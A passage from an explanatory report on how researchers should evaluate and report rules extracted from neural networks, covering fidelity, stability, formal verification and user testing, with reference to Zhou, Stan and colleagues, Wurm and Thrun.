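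4. fidelity for each answer the network gives, compared with always giving its most common answer
5. fidelity on unusual inputs and on the network's errors, with an explanation of how the researchers chose or generated the test inputs
6. all the rules, the way they combine, their size, and the share of inputs left to a default rule
7. how much the answers and conditions change when the extraction is repeated, and when the network is retrained
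8. which rules a tool has proved, refuted or left undecided, with its time limit and its treatment of rounding
9. the results of tests with the intended readers, if the researchers say that people can understand the rules.

The third item is useful for both of Zhou's aims and takes little extra work, because anyone who measures accuracy and fidelity already has the necessary answers. With more than two classes, researchers should also report overall fidelity, since the network and the rules can give different wrong answers. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) does part of this by comparing its rules with both the true labels and the network's answers, using accuracy and F1 on training and test data.

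In their review, Stan and colleagues find that evaluation methods vary widely, few studies involve human participants, and only a minority explicitly link their work to policy or risk controls. They recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy, stating exactly what knowledge the researchers built into the network, and testing explanations with users or auditors when the stakes are high. Proofs also seem to be rare. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun had made one in 1994.
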